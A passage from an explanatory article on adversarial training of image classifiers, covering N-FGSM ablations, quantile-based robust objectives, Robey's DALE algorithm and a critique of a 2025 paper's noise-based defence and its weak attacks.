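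Noise alone doesn't produce this robustness. When de Jorge and colleagues left out the gradient step, the network gained no significant protection against larger attacks, and training without the noise collapsed at every step size they tried. The gradient step also has to be in proportion to the noise. With the noise set to k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% accuracy under attack, while a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

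These results conflict with the idea that noise helps by shortening the perturbation. An N-FGSM perturbation is typically about 1.5 times as long as a plain FGSM perturbation, yet training doesn't collapse. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth, and they cite Bishop's result that small noise acts like a gradient penalty. Their plots of the loss surface support this, as does the four-filter network. A filter that amplifies faint noise should raise the loss on noisy training images, so training would discourage it. The two explanations could both be partly right, since a short step and a smooth surface each make a single gradient more reliable.

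N-FGSM still needs some tuning. At ε = 16/255, a wider network needed k = 4ε on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM also doesn't prevent ordinary robust overfitting. On a longer training schedule, accuracy under attack peaked at 48.5%, then declined to 36.6% without a sudden collapse.

The ImageNet results conflict. At ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training kept 20.6% accuracy under PGD, while FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0.1%. De Jorge and colleagues got 0.1% for plain FGSM, 16.5% with the random start and 17.1% for N-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds because of the computation required. Near the largest workable ε, whether a run collapses may depend on small training details.

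### Between the average and the worst case

All these methods are meant to approximate the maximum loss over the box. Another option is to train on an objective between the average and the maximum loss. Rusak and colleagues did this by training against the most damaging noise distribution they could learn. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes probabilistically robust learning, in which the classifier must be right on most perturbations but not all.

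The three objectives differ in how they turn the losses for one training example into a single number. The last column shows their values for the earlier logistic regression, with 100 inputs and weights of ±0.2, on an image with a clean loss of 0.127. Each input may change by up to 0.1, and the random δ is uniform noise within that limit.

| Objective | Loss for one example | Value for the 100-pixel image |
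|---|---|---|
| Mean | the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) over random δ | 0.128 |
| High quantile | the smallest t such that L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ t with probability 1 − ρ | 0.163 for ρ = 1% |
| Maximum | the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ | 0.693 |

Training then minimises the average of this number over the training examples. As ρ shrinks towards zero, the quantile approaches the maximum extremely slowly. Even if only one draw in a million may exceed it, the quantile here is just 0.21. The gap between the quantile and the maximum widens with the size of the image. In the earlier version with 10,000 inputs, the quantiles are nearly the same, but the maximum loss is 18.

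The quantile is therefore a sensible target only when the disturbances are random and rare failures are tolerable. It is also hard to train on because its value depends on the few draws near the threshold. A common substitute is the average loss over the worst share ρ of the draws. In the example, this average is 0.17. With ρ = 1%, a direct estimate needs about a hundred noisy copies of an image to expect one draw in that share, so it would take far more computation than N-FGSM.

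Robey's thesis also combines noise and gradients in an algorithm called DALE, which searches for perturbations with Langevin steps, adding a random draw to each gradient step. Robey reports that DALE improved on earlier methods in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For natural changes that move pixel values beyond a fixed limit, the thesis proposes training on variations generated by a model that has learned them from data.

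### Gaussian noise on top of adversarial training

A December 2025 paper reports a much larger benefit from noise. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, trained a modified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with both PGD images (ε of about 8/255) and images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. They also added Gaussian noise of the same strength to the attacked test images. Their main results under FGSM were:

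| Training images | Learning rate | Noise added at test time | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Decreasing | No | 78.17% | 47.05% |
| PGD and Gaussian | Decreasing | Yes | 79.87% | 55.95% |
| PGD and Gaussian | Fixed | Yes | 78.65% | 65.41% |

Dang and colleagues credit the rise from 47.05% to 65.41% to the noisy training images, but the learning rate and the test also changed between the two results. With the same learning-rate schedule, the gain is about nine points, and the noise at test time could account for all of it. Chance may also have contributed, since another run with apparently the same settings reached only 50.67%.

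Dang and colleagues didn't test an attack that accounts for the noise. They crafted each adversarial image first and then added noise, which they say was meant to disrupt the perturbation. The noise is about three times as long as the FGSM perturbation. The four attacks in the paper are standard versions that don't average their gradients over noise draws.

Other results in the paper suggest that the attacks were too weak. Accuracy was 83% under DeepFool and 81% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, both higher than on clean images. DeepFool looks for the shortest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary and stops as soon as it finds one, so even slight noise can move the image back across it.

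The pattern is even clearer in a test of federated learning, in which ten clients each train on their own data and a server averages their weights. The averaged network correctly classified 66% of clean images, 52% of images attacked with FGSM and 77% of those attacked with PGD. PGD should be the stronger attack, and no worst-case attack should raise accuracy, because it can always leave an image unchanged. Unless Dang and colleagues measured these figures on different sets of images, the attacks were not finding the worst perturbations.

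A convincing test would train one network with the noisy images and one without, using the same learning rate. It would then attack both networks with and without noise at test time, averaging the gradients over the noise when the defence uses noise.
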